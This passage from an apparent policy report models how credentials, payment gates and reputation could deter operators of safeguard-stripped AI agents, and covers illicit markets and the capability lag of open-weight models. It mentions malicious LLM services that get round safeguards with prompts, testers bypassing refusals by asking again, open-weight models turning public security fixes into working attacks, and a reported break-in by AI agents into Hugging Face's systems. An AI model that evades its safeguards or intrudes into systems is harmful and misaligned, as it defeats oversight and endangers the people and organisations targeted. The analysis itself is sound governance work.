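Judging players only by whether they helped is also flawed, because a discriminator that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation, much as an agent that turns away a fraudster may get a bad review from him. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) describes later research on better rules for judging, including the "leading eight", under which cooperation is stable and nearly complete. Those rules are harder for observers to apply, and Nakamura and Masuda (2011) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity under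 Incomplete Observation* that observers may not know the reputations of the players they are judging.

Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could develop among AIs but expects it to leave humans out. People rarely cooperate with ravens, he says, because ravens have little to offer them, and much more capable AIs might see humans the same way. This is a serious objection to relying on reciprocity in the long run, but it has less force while people own the bank accounts, the data centres and the businesses that agents want to sell to. Hendrycks considers incentives and institutions more promising than reciprocity, and a payment network that refuses certain agents is one such institution.

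### How much business has to be closed to stripped agents

Customers can refuse to deal with a seller, whereas the players in Nowak and Sigmund's model can't choose their partners. A simple calculation shows how much business customers would have to withhold. It is an illustration original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Let ordinary profit be 1. This is what a rule-following agent earns in a month if it can serve the whole market and doesn't have to pay for a credential.

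| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Gated share: the part of the market that requires an accepted credential | to be worked out |
| s | Fraction of the gated share that stripped agents reach with borrowed or false credentials | 0 to 0.8 |
| e | Edge: extra profit from running a stripped agent | 0.3 |
| k | Cost of the credential to a rule-following operator | 0.05 |

The rule-following agent serves everybody and earns 1 − k. The stripped agent serves the ungated part of the market, 1 − p, and the part of the gated share it can sneak into, sp. On that business it earns 1 + e for every 1 that an ordinary agent would earn. Following the rules therefore pays at least as well if

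1 − k ≥ (1 + e)[1 − (1 − s)p]

or, rearranged,

(1 − s)p ≥ 1 − (1 − k)/(1 + e)

With an edge of 30% and a credential that costs 5% of profit, the right-hand side is about 0.27. If no stripped agent can get a credential, following the rules is more profitable once more than 27% of the market requires one. If stripped agents can reach half of the gated business, that threshold doubles to 54%. If they can reach 80% of it, following the rules is less profitable even when every customer requires a credential.

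The table gives the required gated share for three sizes of edge, again with k at 0.05.

| Edge | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 27% | 68% |
| 30% | 27% | 36% | 54% | Impossible |
| 100% | 53% | 70% | Impossible | Impossible |

The edge could well be larger than 30%. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, a seller could earn almost 240% more from fakes than from honest goods. With s at zero, the gate would have to cover 72% of the market to cancel that advantage, though real buyers would be harder to fool.

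A gate also does less good if it turns away honest agents. Suppose they can't get into a tenth of the gated business, perhaps because a website bans every agent or an auditor rejects modified models. The share of the market the gate must cover then rises only from 27% to 29% if s is zero, but from 54% to 64% if s is a half. An expensive credential has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent's deposit cost 16% of its fees. With k at 0.16, the gate would have to cover 35% of the market even if it kept out every stripped agent.

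A more awkward assumption in the calculation is that each operator runs only one kind of agent. An operator could run a certified, rule-following agent for customers who ask for credentials and a stripped one for everyone else. It would then earn more than an honest operator as long as part of the market stayed open. If 54% of the market were gated, the stripped agent would add 30% to the profit from the other 46%, or about 0.14 a month.

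To deter this operator, someone has to link the two agents and shut out the honest one for what the stripped one did. If the operator would lose a month of gated business, worth 0.54, the chance of detection has to be at least 26% a month. With a gated share of 27%, that chance would have to be at least 81%. Longer bans would allow a lower chance of detection. Identity binding matters most here, because a certificate that covers only one agent has no effect on the operator's other agent.

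### What anyone has measured

| System | Gated share (p) | What stripped agents can reach (s) | Cost to honest operators (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Not measured, as the proposals included no trials | Not measured, but high if anyone can get an ID | Not measured |
| ERC-8004 registry | Not measured | No barrier, because registration is open | Partly measured: a rating typically costs from 0.3 to 5.5 cents |
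| Card-network approval | Not measured, but agents make very few purchases so far | No published figures | No published figures |
| Identity checks for cloud customers | Not measured, and no general US requirement found in force | Not measured, but high for a stripped agent's operator with a registered company | Not measured |
| Tests of which model is running | Not measured | Partly measured for substituted models, but not for stripped copies | Partly measured: under 16 cents for one type of test |
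| Insurance and audits | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured as a share of profit |
| Deposits | Not measured | Not measured, and depends on proving misconduct | Calculated at 16% of fees in one example |

No row has all three numbers, so nobody can yet say that a particular system meets the condition. The size of the edge in a real market is also unknown.

The registry is the clearest case because its weakness doesn't depend on a missing number. If every stripped agent can register, s is 1 and the left-hand side of the condition is zero, so persuading more customers to require registration would not help.

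Card networks have almost the opposite problem. They can turn agents away, but so far they control very little of the business that agents do. Nobody has published s for card networks, but testers in a pilot could measure it directly by applying with stripped agents, counting how many get through, and measuring how much business those agents win before anyone removes them.

If cloud providers refused to serve a stripped agent, the agent would only become more expensive to run, so the calculation would show a somewhat smaller edge rather than a large gated share.

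### A model four months behind

A stripped agent by definition runs on an open-weight model, while its rule-following competitor can use the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared leading open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many capability tests. It reported in May 2026 that the open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

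If the weaker model loses customers or makes more mistakes, the lag reduces the edge. Suppose the lag lowers the stripped agent's profit by 10% on every job. An edge of 30% then shrinks to 17%, and the required gated share, with no false credentials, falls from 27% to 19%. If the lag lowered profit by 27%, following the rules would be more profitable even without a gate.

Nobody has measured how much profit four months of progress adds, and the amount must vary a lot between jobs. Finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software may need the newest model, but merging duplicate addresses doesn't. Both agents in the data-cleaning example run on the same open-weight model, so the lag gives the honest one no advantage. Even for a difficult job, the advantage lasts only until open-weight models can do that job well.

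The size of the lag also depends on the test.

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best earlier proprietary scores in December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities in October and about seven months in a test of furniture assembly.
- In finance, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a research benchmark, so for some work there may be no lag.

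Public tests may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often reach them through outside providers that may run them badly.

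The lower price of open-weight models helps offset their lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An operator selling a $20 job would keep far more of the money with DeepSeek. But honest operators can use DeepSeek too, so the saving gives stripped agents an edge only where customers or auditors insist on closed models, a rule that would also shut out honest users of open-weight models.

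### Buyers who want a rule-breaker

Business from customers who want an agent to break the law lies outside the gates, however many legitimate companies require a credential.

To include it in the calculation, let e cover only what a stripped agent gains from ordinary customers, and let d be its profit from forbidden jobs. The condition becomes

(1 − s)p ≥ 1 − (1 − k − d)/(1 + e)

With e at 0.3, k at 0.05 and no false credentials, forbidden jobs worth 20% of an ordinary profit raise the required gated share from 27% to 42%, and forbidden jobs worth 50% raise it to 65%. If they are worth more than 95%, the operator does better with a stripped agent even if every legitimate customer refuses it.

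The history of illicit online markets gives little reason to expect distrust to keep this trade small, even though a buyer who is cheated over a stolen client list can't go to court. Silk Road, an anonymous website that ran from 2011 to 2013 and was used mostly to sell drugs, held buyers' payments until delivery and published ratings of sellers. Christin (2013), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, estimated sales of about $1.2 million a month and found that nearly 98% of ratings were positive. Such ratings probably leave out some unhappy buyers, as they do on legal sites, but they worked well enough for buyers to keep paying anonymous sellers.

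Drug dealers got good reviews for sending what they had promised, and the people harmed by the drugs had no say in those reviews. A reputation system would likewise reward the agent that reliably cleans stolen client lists.

The US authorities shut Silk Road down in October 2013. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, followed 16 markets over more than two years and found that the closure had led to a set of competing sites. The top 1% of sellers made about half of all sales, so an established name was evidently valuable there too. The markets also had frauds of their own, as when the operators of Evolution disappeared in March 2015 with the money they were holding for customers. Losses like that make illicit trade more expensive, but they didn't stop it.

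There is already a market for AI models that ignore rules. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues examined 212 malicious services built on language models and sold in underground markets. Some used models without safeguards, and others used prompts to get around commercial models' safeguards. The second group is also a problem for closed developers, and the four-month lag doesn't apply to it.

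Cutting off payment has worked better when illegal sellers needed ordinary customers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software in their study. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that complaints to the card networks got sellers' accounts closed, which badly damaged their business because they couldn't easily find another bank. Those buyers wanted to pay by card, but a fraudster who hires an agent may be willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

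Demand for forbidden jobs is limited, though. If those jobs together were worth 500 ordinary profits a month, they could support about 525 stripped agents, each earning 0.95 of an ordinary profit. Any more agents would have to compete for the same customers, and some would earn less than they could by following the rules. Gates around the legal market could therefore limit stripped agents to roughly the number the illegal market can support.

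### When a few agents are enough

How much safer it is to have fewer stripped agents depends on the kind of harm. If each agent invents telephone numbers for its own customers, cutting the population from 1,000 agents to 50 prevents about 95% of the damage. The chance of at least one rare disaster falls by less. If each agent has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, at least one is almost certain with 1,000 agents, and there is still a 39% chance with 50.

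The 50 that remain would also be unrepresentative. Operators who mainly want to sell data cleaning would have switched to rule-following agents. Those left would include operators whose criminal customers pay well, and others, such as spies or saboteurs, who don't depend on selling anything and so wouldn't be deterred by losing customers.

Open-weight models can already do some serious work for malicious users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers, who simply asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they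 no longer think it possible to keep powerful offensive tools away from such users.

Defenders can use the same models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

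The Firefox attacks support both of them. The danger lasted only until users received the update, so faster updates would have protected them from every attacker, including those with no reputation to lose. But many organisations can't update quickly, and a reputation system gives the attacker no reason to wait until they have.
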